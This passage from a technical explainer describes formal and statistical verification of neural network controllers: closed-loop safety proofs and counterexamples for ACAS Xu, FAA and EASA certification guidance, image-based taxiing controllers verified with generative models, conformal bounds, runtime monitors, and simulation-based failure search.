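The type of calculation matters too. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply together values that each depend on the input, then pass the results through softmax, so splitting the problem into cases cannot make these calculations linear. The α,β-CROWN team had to make the competition's vision transformers unusually small, with two or three layers, and these models classify only about 60% of images correctly. The team also removed images for which a simple method could find a proof or a counterexample, so the remaining problems are hard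 partly because of this selection.

A rule that barely holds is also harder to prove than one with a wide margin, because even a slightly loose bound leaves it unproven. A 2026 set of 60 problems used image classifiers trained to be robust and easier to certify. The set was chosen to include images that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the best result was 38 problems solved.

### ACAS Xu in under two minutes

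The ACAS Xu problems have become much easier for the best verifiers. The competition uses the original ten properties but checks the first four on all 45 networks, making 186 queries in total. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled every query within the 116-second limit. Those queries include property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, and property 7, which Reluplex never finished.

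For property 6, this is a speedup of more than 1,500 times, and it could be much higher because 116 seconds is only an upper limit. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware, since these verifiers ran on machines with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier written by Konstantin Kaulen, shows roughly how much simple techniques can do. It searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting an input to bring it closer to breaking the rule, then tries to prove the rule with linear bounds, without any splits. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. The other 85 proofs needed more sophisticated methods, such as branch and bound.

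The new totals are consistent with those from 2017. Reluplex had proved 130 of the 186 queries and found counterexamples to 36. The other 20 were either unfinished or untried. If all of Reluplex's answers were right, the new totals imply that 9 of those 20 hold and 11 fail. Some of the 11 may involve the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out when they checked the close-ahead rule.

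## Whether the aircraft stay apart: closed-loop checks of ACAS Xu

The best verifiers can now answer every ACAS Xu query quickly, but each query concerns a single advisory, and whether two aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of advisories.

Suppose an intruder is approaching from directly ahead and a rule requires the network to advise a turn. Strong left and strong right both satisfy the rule. If the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second and turns left for ten seconds, it ends up about 2,560 feet to the side of its original path. If the advice instead alternates between left and right every second, all ten advisories still satisfy the rule, but the ownship ends up only about 260 feet to the side, inside the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision.

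### Where an advisory is safe

One way to account for the aircraft's motion is to work out where each advisory is safe, then check whether the system ever gives that advisory where it is unsafe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) does this for a version of ACAS X that advises only climbs and descents. It models the near-collision zone as a hockey puck around the ownship and traces every path the ownship could take in response to an advisory. The advisory is safe if the puck touches the intruder on none of those paths.

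For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model requires the pilot to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. At that minimum, the ownship reaches its target speed after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It takes another 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining 61 feet needed to be 100 feet above the intruder. If the pilot reacts at once, the advisory is safe as long as the aircraft have more than about five and a half seconds before they come within 500 feet horizontally. The fuller model gives the pilot up to five seconds to respond and lets the ownship climb or descend in the meantime, so the safe region is smaller.

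Jeannin and colleagues proved these regions correct using KeYmaera, a program for proving properties of systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They could not analyze the ACAS X table directly in this way because it defines more than 29 million regions, so they compared its advisories with the safe regions and found some conflicts. A conflict means that at least one response allowed by the model would lead to a near collision unless a later advisory prevented it.

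Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) applied the same approach to neural networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They used Reluplex to check whether networks trained on a simplified collision-avoidance policy ever gave an advisory outside that advisory's safe region, and found thousands of counterexamples.

### Following every encounter forward

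Reachability analysis follows the encounter from start to finish, including every change of advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied it to two simplified systems that they built because parts of ACAS X were not public. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns, as ACAS Xu does. The method has five steps:

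1. Divide all the possible states of an encounter into small boxes, called cells.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network can give anywhere in each cell.
3. Mark the cells where an encounter can begin, such as those at the edge of sensor range.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. The cells that overlap this region, together with any where a new encounter could begin, become the new marked set.
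5. Stop without a proof if a marked cell is in the near-collision zone. Stop with a proof if the marked set is the same as it was a second earlier, because it will then never change. Otherwise, repeat step 4.

Suppose in one cell a level-flying intruder is 200 to 220 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 5 to 10 feet per second. In this cell, the only possible advisory is to descend, and the pilot responds with a downward acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is between 196 and 221 feet above the ownship. If each cell is 20 feet high, this range overlaps three cells, and the method marks all three. The lowest one begins at 180 feet, which is 16 feet closer than the aircraft could really be.

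The next step moves the whole of each marked cell forward, including the parts that no aircraft can reach. The method also assumes that an advisory possible anywhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. These over-approximations make the marked set too large, but it still includes every encounter that the model allows. If the set never touches the near-collision zone, this proves that no encounter in the model does. The set may also touch the zone only because of an encounter that could never happen. Smaller cells reduce these false alarms but take longer to check.

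### What the forward method proved

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into 653,600 cells. ReluVal, a verifier based on bound propagation, took 5.5 hours of processor time to find the possible advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the intruder flew level and that the pilot followed each climb or descent advisory immediately with a fixed acceleration. Under these assumptions, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart in height when they lost horizontal separation. The marked set stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the proof also covers an intruder that stays directly above or below the ownship indefinitely.

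They then let the pilot's acceleration vary. The proof still held for variations of up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction, but with a minimum separation of 101 feet, one foot outside the near-collision zone. It failed at 6 feet per second squared. The pilot's response has to be limited because the analysis counts any path to a near collision as a failure, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead uses a probabilistic model to derive guarantees for networks based on VerticalCAS.

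The analysis also found a problem when pilots respond slowly. If the intruder is slightly above, the system advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an older advisory may climb past the intruder, which makes the system reverse its advice, and this can happen repeatedly. With a delay of up to three seconds, many near collisions became reachable. When a rule blocked second reversals, the proof held again.

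Checking HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even though the ownship always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. If the intruder flew straight and the ownship turned exactly as advised, the aircraft stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that alerted more often, and with these the proof held for a variation of 0.2 degrees per second.

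The safety proof for HorizontalCAS failed with position errors of up to 5%. Many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the advice could alternate until the aircraft nearly collided. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. False alarms contributed to this failure, but an intruder at least as fast and maneuverable as the ownship can in fact chase it into a near collision.

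### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran studied the 45 ACAS Xu networks themselves over the full range of speeds for which they were trained, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and up to 1,200 for the intruder. They worked backward from every possible near collision to find the situations that could have come before it.

Given the speeds, headings and advisory, the model determines exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. The method keeps an earlier state only if a network would have given that advisory there, then repeats the calculation from the states it kept. If no earlier states remain, no encounter can lead to that near collision. If the method reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision, because the system is inactive at that distance and an encounter can begin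 there.

Bak and Tran also changed the system so that it rounds its inputs to a grid before running a network. Every state in the same grid box then produces the same advisory, so running the network once for each box finds every advisory it can give. This works for any size or type of network, but a proof covers only the rounded system. When the method found a path to a near collision, they replayed the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft stayed apart in the replay, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and tried again.

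With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they had 1,267,200 groups of near-collision states to check. The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks also failed. They describe four such encounters in detail:

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
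| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship turned back into the path of an intruder approaching from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | The networks kept advising right turns until the aircraft passed 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision |

The third encounter is marginal, since another 18 inches of separation would have satisfied the rule. The second is much more serious. Based on the speeds and angles in Bak and Tran's trace, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the networks advised a weak right turn while the intruder was still more than ten miles away, and the ownship kept turning right until the intruder passed within 254 feet.

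In this case the system caused a near collision instead of preventing one. Bak and Tran use this example to criticize the usual evaluation of such systems, which compares the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can reduce the total and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Bak and Tran think a jump in the measured angle probably caused the fourth encounter. The system measures the intruder's direction from −180 to 180 degrees, and the two ends of the scale meet directly behind the ownship. When the intruder passed through that point, the input jumped from one end of the scale to the other, and the advice switched from left to right.

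They did prove that the rounded system avoids every near collision when the ownship flies fast, at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

The backward method also took much less computation than the forward one. At the fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on 128 processors. That is at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for the forward method. However, Julian and Kochenderfer's result applies to their networks without rounding.

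Random simulation would have found some of the failures. When both aircraft were at the same height, about 17 in every 1.5 million simulated encounters ended in a near collision. But in 150 million such simulations, the fastest ownship speed in any failure was 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

### Why the earlier proofs still hold

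These failures don't contradict the properties that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, because the encounters pass through states that the properties don't cover. The close-ahead rule, for example, covers only a fast ownship with an intruder almost directly in front. In the second encounter, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second and the intruder was behind it.

Property 6 does not apply to that encounter, although Katz and colleagues proved it for the same network that advised the turn. The property requires "clear of conflict" for distant intruders, and its range of distances includes the point where the turn began. But it covers only intruders whose heading is within about 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite to the ownship's, and here the headings differed by 17 degrees.

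Adding more rules of this kind would not necessarily solve the problem. To write a rule for every state, an engineer would have to know which advisories are safe in that state, and that depends on what the system will advise afterwards.

Bak and Tran limit their conclusion to the early prototype named in their title. They did not test the tables in the published standard or estimate how often such encounters occur in real traffic. In three of the four encounters, the intruder is faster than any airliner in service, although its speed is within the range the networks were trained to handle. They also did not check whether the original table would have given the same advice, so compression may not have caused the failures.

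A proof under their assumptions would also have been limited, because their intruder always flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted the intruder's maneuvers, which limits the value of those analyses' guarantees in real airspace.

### Closed-loop tools in 2026

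ARCH-COMP is an annual event at which developers test closed-loop verifiers on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools took part in the 2026 category for neural network controllers. One was CROWN-Reach, which extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops. The 12 problems included VerticalCAS but not the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

The VerticalCAS problem begins with the ownship about 130 feet above the intruder and descending. The ownship must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at every one-second step for ten seconds. Three tools attempted a version in which the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. All three proved this separation for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. Two of them also tried a version with the worst acceleration,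 and proved separation only at 19.5 feet per second. Every answer took less than half a second.

The violations are weak evidence about the controller. At 28.5 feet per second, the ownship would be less than 100 feet above the intruder after two seconds even if it immediately began the strongest climb in the model, so no advisory could have satisfied the rule. Breaking the rule is also not a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. The original problem is harder because it lets the pilot choose a different acceleration every second, but the tools that reported results fixed the method of choosing in advance.

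Over-approximation remains a major obstacle. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the set of states calculated by the tool CORA grew too large to prove anything, and no other tool solved the problem either. Another problem is to balance a pole on a cart with a controller that acts 50 times a second, so errors can build up over many steps. Only CORA solved it, and only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

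The controllers were also small, with at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues found that the returning tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become much faster on several.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aircraft certification normally depends on tracing each part of a design back to a requirement. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for its systems, then for individual components, and show that each level satisfies the one above. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that this method fails for a trained network because nobody can trace thousands of weights to particular requirements.

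The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The ACAS Xu networks are learned AI. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI but wants new methods for showing compliance. It also requires developers to assess each updated version before deployment. It treats learning AI as a research topic.

The agency plans to gain experience with low-risk uses first, such as small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. It works with the company on each project to decide what evidence is needed. In 2024 it estimated that regulators might agree on common methods for high-risk learned systems in three to five years. Collision avoidance would probably have to wait for those methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*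 (2026) also reports uncertainty about how to certify such uses with confidence.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing more detailed rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) asks developers to state where and how a system will operate and to show that it performs safely throughout that range. They must justify their choice of training data, test the system in abnormal conditions, and monitor it after deployment. They must also show that the role given to people is realistic, because placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

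Closed-loop analysis can contribute to this evidence. For example, Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system is safe for a range of fast ownship speeds. They suggest that rounding, which usually reduces performance slightly, could also help with certification because it makes the system behave like a large lookup table. But neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's paper requires a formal proof.

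The European rules are still incomplete. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the regulations for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

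Industry engineers are writing a standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for developing machine-learned aircraft components. In August 2025, slides from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. The committee expects to publish supporting documents in mid-2027, including one on how far the standard applies to reinforcement learning.

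## Taxiing by camera: verifying a controller that sees images

An engineer checking ACAS Xu can have a verifier cover every distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet because each input has a physical meaning and a known range, but a camera image has no such ranges.

Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet steers an aircraft on the ground using a camera. A neural network uses a picture to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centerline, and a controller steers according to that estimate, as Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues describe in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

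Sydney Katz, who teaches Stanford's validation course, worked with Corso, Kochenderfer and Christopher Strong to verify a small system modeled on TaxiNet. They published the method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The modeled aircraft taxis at 5 meters per second. Write p for its distance from the centerline in meters and θ for its heading error in degrees. The steering angle, also in degrees, is

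φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is parallel to the centerline and 5 meters to one side steers 3.7 degrees back toward the centerline. Over the next second, the aircraft turns about 3.7 degrees and moves about 16 centimeters closer to the centerline.

The aircraft's safety depends on the network's estimates of p and θ from images, because the controller never receives the true values. If the estimated position is always off by one meter, the aircraft settles one meter from the centerline, because the formula gives a steering angle of zero there.

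### Which images count as real

The original color images are 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. The Stanford team shrank each one to 8 by 16 grayscale pixels, or 128 numbers. With 256 shades per pixel, there are still about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and almost all look like static.

A specification needs a set of allowed inputs. For this controller, the set should contain every image the camera could take from a given position, but nobody knows how to write that set down. Allowing all 10³⁰⁸ possible images would be useless, since some pattern of static would probably make the network report a wildly wrong position. Local robustness doesn't help much either, because it covers small changes to the pixels of one image, and moving the aircraft a meter to the left changes the whole image.

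### A generator in place of the camera

The Stanford team replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the images. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images, another network learns to distinguish them from the training images, and both improve through the competition.

This generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the runway centerline, its heading error, and two latent variables with no assigned meaning. The generator learns to use the latent variables for other differences between images, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is.

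The team first trained a large generator, then trained a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller generator uses only fully connected layers and ReLU units so that a verifier could handle it. The team fed its 128 output pixels directly into the controller's network, which makes the pixels a hidden layer of the combined network and leaves a verifier only four inputs to consider. For the proof, the team narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the area of possible latent pairs.

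The rest of the analysis resembles the forward method for HorizontalCAS, but each cell has a range of possible steering angles instead of a set of advisories. The team used 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimeters by half a degree. The latent variables can take any allowed values at every step, so the proof doesn't assume that conditions stay the same during a run.

They checked whether the aircraft stays within 10 meters of the centerline, beyond which it would leave the runway, and whether the controller brings it close to the center. They proved the second property for every start within 10 meters and 10 degrees of the centerline by showing that the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region around the middle and stops changing. For the first property, they published a map of the safe starting states instead of a percentage.

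A limit of 10 meters is much looser than Boeing's 1.5. The controller is also a simplification, since it works from 128 gray pixels.

### How much of the runway is safe

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak reran the taxi case with their own version of the method. With one steering decision per second, as in the original, they found that 90% of the cells were safe. Some of the other 10% would be unsafe under any controller. For example, an aircraft 9.9 meters from the centerline and pointing 10 degrees outward leaves the runway in about a tenth of a second.

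The share proved safe fell from 89% at two decisions per second to 76% at ten and zero at 100, although more frequent decisions should improve steering. At 100 decisions per second, the aircraft moves sideways by at most 2.5 centimeters between decisions, even when it points 30 degrees off course. But the method marks whole cells, so the marked region can grow by a full cell width at every step until it reaches the edge of the runway.

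ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues got around this by replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, which let them analyze a controller that steers continuously. They found 84% of the cells safe. All these percentages are provisional because they depend on the error margins being wide enough. Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could not confirm or rule this out for about 80% of the cells. They confirmed it for most of the rest and found a few margins about 5% too narrow. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the safe share for continuous steering from 84% to 83%.

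Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced the over-approximation in another way. They combined the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion into one calculation, then joined two control steps before rounding the result to cells. In their rerun of the original method, the reachable set settled at 661 cells after 22 seconds. The two-step method reduced it to 240 cells, but analyzing every cell took 3,955 hours of computing time, compared with 51 hours for one step.

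None of this makes the generated images more like real ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

### Images the generator cannot make

The proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so the controller could still steer off the runway if the camera takes an image the generator can't produce. The generator may also draw images that the camera would never take. The verifier then checks more than it needs to, and the proof may fail even though the controller is safe on real images.

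The Stanford team therefore measured recall, the share of real images that the generator can reproduce to within a given deviation. Katz's thesis defense, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), plots recall against the allowed deviation and uses the curves to compare two versions of the generator. Recall is the right kind of measurement because it drops when the generator misses real images, which is dangerous, but not when it produces unrealistic ones, which is harmless.

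However, the team calculated recall on the training images, which a generator should reproduce better than new ones. The "real" images came from the flight simulator X-Plane, so even perfect recall would not show how well X-Plane represents an actual runway. Small differences in pixels can also cause large differences in the estimated position, as research on adversarial examples has shown.

In September 2026, Stanford's Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared the original taxi generators with a new kind, which they call "world models", on images held out of training (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*). They train the world models directly to reproduce each image, with no competing network.

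| Generator | Parameters | Pixel error (lower is better) | Structural similarity (1 means identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, large | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Original, small | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The largest world model has about 21% less pixel error than the small original, which has almost the same number of parameters. But these are averages, and a safety proof can fail because of a few unusual images.

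In a world model, each latent variable stands for a physical quantity, such as lighting, which may be the more important change. People at an airport can check that the lighting is within a given range before they let the aircraft move, which they couldn't do with a range of ±0.8 for an unnamed variable.

Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, and did not repeat the taxi proof with the new generators. Cai and colleagues had introduced the braking case and left 38% of it unresolved. Using the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. The controller probably did not cause most of these failures, because the modeled car slows by only about 7.9 meters per second every second at full braking, and in nearly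 a third of the grid it starts too close to the obstacle to stop.

They also settled more than 80% of a color version using a world model. They trained and tested their world models on simulated images and state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera.

Researchers disagree about whether a generator should have latent variables. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that latent variables without physical meaning make a verifier consider far more images than the camera produces. Their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They also train it so that the controller responds to the generated image as it does to the real one, reasoning that most background pixels don't affect the steering. In a braking system and three simple control problems, their bounds were 1.9 to 69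 times narrower than those from a GAN.

Using one image per state tightens the bounds, but the proof no longer covers a change in the light or a shadow on the pavement. Akinwande and colleagues make this objection to deterministic world models, and it seems decisive for a camera that has to work outdoors. Using physical latent variables addresses the complaint that latent variables are meaningless, and still lets the images of a state vary.

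### Bounding the error instead of drawing the image

Another approach avoids generating images. The controller uses only the network's estimates of position and heading, so it may be enough to know the maximum error in those estimates. Some researchers call this limit a "perception contract". One of them, Luca Carlone, explains in a Nautilus article that perception doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough not to endanger safety.

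Conformal prediction is a way to obtain such a limit from data. Suppose engineers run the taxi network on 99 images for which they know the true position, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 0.8 meters, the error on a new image will be at most 0.8 meters with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with N recorded errors and an accepted failure probability of α, the limit is the error at position

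⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. The method makes no assumption about how the network works. It does assume that the new image and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Errors recorded at noon don't justify a limit for dusk.

A taxi run involves many images, and the limit has to hold for all of them. With 20 images and an overall failure probability of 5%, the simplest method allows each image only 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recorded runs. With exactly 399, the limit for each step is the largest error recorded at that step, which can be wide enough to make the safety proof fail.

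In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) narrow the limits by dividing the possible states into regions and setting separate limits for each, since a network may be accurate in some situations and poor in others. They then use these limits in ordinary reachability analysis. On a simulated car climbing a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car, their method produced much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method that varies the limits over time.

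The resulting guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%, for runs like the recorded ones. It is weaker than a proof for every input, but it can apply to real camera images if engineers collect them. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust versions of the method when the recorded images come from a simulator. These versions widen the limit to allow for a difference between simulation and reality, but someone still has to decide how large that difference could be.

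Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate probabilities for TaxiNet itself by grouping the network's estimates into a few classes and modeling the taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. They estimate how often the network picks the wrong class instead of determining which images are possible. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* combines the two approaches, using an image generator and reachability analysis with statistical bounds that hold for any probability distribution.

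### Noticing an unfamiliar image

All these guarantees can fail when the camera captures something new, such as snow on the runway. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each image during operation and raises an alarm if it looks unlike the images the system was designed to handle. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) explains that the robot can then switch to a fail-safe mode or hand control to a person.

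*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) reports a monitor built into a prototype taxiing system. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the image. Training pushes the numbers for familiar images toward zero. The monitor turns them into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

conf(z) = (e^(−z₁²/2) × e^(−z₂²/2) × …)^(1/κ)

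Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the numbers an image is compressed to, and κ is a scaling constant. With two numbers and κ = 2, an image compressed to (0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1) scores 0.61, and (3, 3) scores 0.01. The prototype calculated the score in real time with moderate extra computation, and it flagged unusual images.

A monitor could in principle address the Stanford proof's limitation by raising an alarm whenever the camera took an image that the generator couldn't produce. The aircraft would then rely on the controller only where the proof applies. But this monitor's score depends instead on how another network compresses the image, and that network may give an unfamiliar image numbers close to zero. An image could also score as familiar and still lie outside the generator's range.

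Engineers must also choose the score at which the alarm sounds. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous images but also stops the aircraft for harmless shadows. False alarms are tolerable on a taxiway, where an aircraft moving at 5 meters per second can brake. They are a bigger problem in the air. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies monitors to vision-based landing, where an alarm may force the aircraft to abandon its approach.

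## Searching for failures in simulation

The taxiing proofs dealt with a small network, a shrunken image and an aircraft described by two numbers. The software that drives a truck on a highway is far larger, and a supplier may refuse to share parts of it. Katz and colleagues wrote out the ACAS Xu networks as conditions for a solver, but nobody can do that for a system like this. Engineers can still run it in a simulator and look for failures without using its internal structure. This method, called black-box testing, works on any system that can be run, from an autopilot to a language model.

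In their 2020 survey, Corso and colleagues describe these methods using a common framework. The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. The tester chooses the disturbances, such as wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. Each run turns a sequence of disturbances, x, into a sequence of states, f(x), and counts as a failure if those states violate the specification. Engineers use data or expert judgment to build a probability model, p(x), of how likely each sequence of disturbances is in real use.

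### Three tasks

Falsification means finding any failure at all. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation means estimating how often failures occur when the disturbances follow p(x).

Suppose two gusts of wind push a drone toward a wall, and the drone hits the wall if their strengths add up to 5 or more. The strengths are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on zero with about 68% of its values between −1 and 1.

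- **Falsification:** gusts of 5 and 0 cause a crash, which is enough to complete this task.
- **Most likely failure:** this is a pair of gusts of 2.5 each, which is about 500 times as likely as gusts of 5 and 0.
- **Failure probability:** the drone crashes about once in 4,900 flights.

Falsification suits aviation, where engineers want to know about any way a system might fail. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Corso said that finding any failure at all is too low a standard for testing a car in a city, because some pathological situation will always cause a crash. Testers learn more from likely crashes.

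Random search finds rare failures slowly because it doesn't use the results of safe runs to choose what to try next. Most methods therefore score each run by how close it came to failing. For the near mid-air collision rule, the score at each moment is the larger of the horizontal separation minus 500 feet and the vertical separation minus 100 feet. The flight's score is the lowest value reached, and a negative score means a violation. If two aircraft are 50 feet apart vertically, a horizontal separation of 700 feet scores 200 and one of 520 feet scores 20. The search should then try variations on the flight that scored 20.

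Corso and colleagues group the search methods into four families:

| Family | How it searches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Adjusts a whole sequence of disturbances to lower the score | The space of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run |
| Path planning | Grows a tree of states outward from the starting state | Usually needs a simulator that can replay or restore states exactly |
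| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error which disturbance to apply next | Can need many runs and delicate training |
| Importance sampling | Makes failures more frequent, then corrects for having done so | Needs many examples of failure |

### How many safe runs are enough

Engineers can also run the simulator with disturbances drawn from p(x) and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)^N. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, engineers need enough safe runs that a system failing once in a million would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

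N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,996,000

In general, the test needs about 3/p runs, all without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs to support the same claim. The survey gives a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is much too cautious for rare events and would require about 1.8 trillion runs here.

Estimating the failure rate takes even more runs than showing that it is low, because the estimate depends on seeing failures. With plain sampling, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and p is the probability of failure in each run, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures.

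### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, q(x), in which failures are common. Weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x) then corrects for the extra failures.

Consider the chance that a single gust exceeds 5, which is 2.9 in 10 million. Plain sampling needs about 350 million draws for a 10% relative error. An engineer could instead draw from a bell curve centered on 5, so that about half the draws are failures. The weight of a draw above 5 is

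p(x)/q(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

and a draw below 5 counts as zero. Suppose the first four draws are 4.2, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.8. The first two contribute nothing, and the others have weights of 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.07 × 10⁻⁶. The average over all four is 5.8 in 10 million, which is already within about a factor of two of the true value.

The variance of one weighted draw is about 5.7 times the square of the true probability. The relative error after N draws is therefore √(5.7/N), which falls to 10% at about 570 draws. That is roughly 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

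The method can also be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose that gusts below −5 cause a crash too, so the true probability is 5.7 in 10 million. An engineer who samples only around 5 will almost never draw a value below −5, because −5 is ten standard deviations away. The estimate will settle at 2.9 in 10 million, and its small statistical error will make it look reliable.

For a real system, nobody knows in advance where all the failures are. The ideal q(x) would produce only failures, in proportion to their real likelihood, but calculating it requires the probability that engineers are trying to estimate, so practical methods learn an approximation. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of disturbances, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, fits a new distribution to them and repeats.

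Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The chance that a gust exceeds 1 is 0.159, and the chance that a gust above 1 also exceeds 2 is 0.143. The chances for the next three steps, up to 5, are 0.0593, 0.0235 and 0.00905. Each of these five chances is large enough to estimate with a modest number of runs, and multiplying them gives the chance that a gust exceeds 5, which is 2.9 in 10 million. Companies that test self-driving cars already use similar techniques, according to the practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in the industry. They said a key limitation is the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

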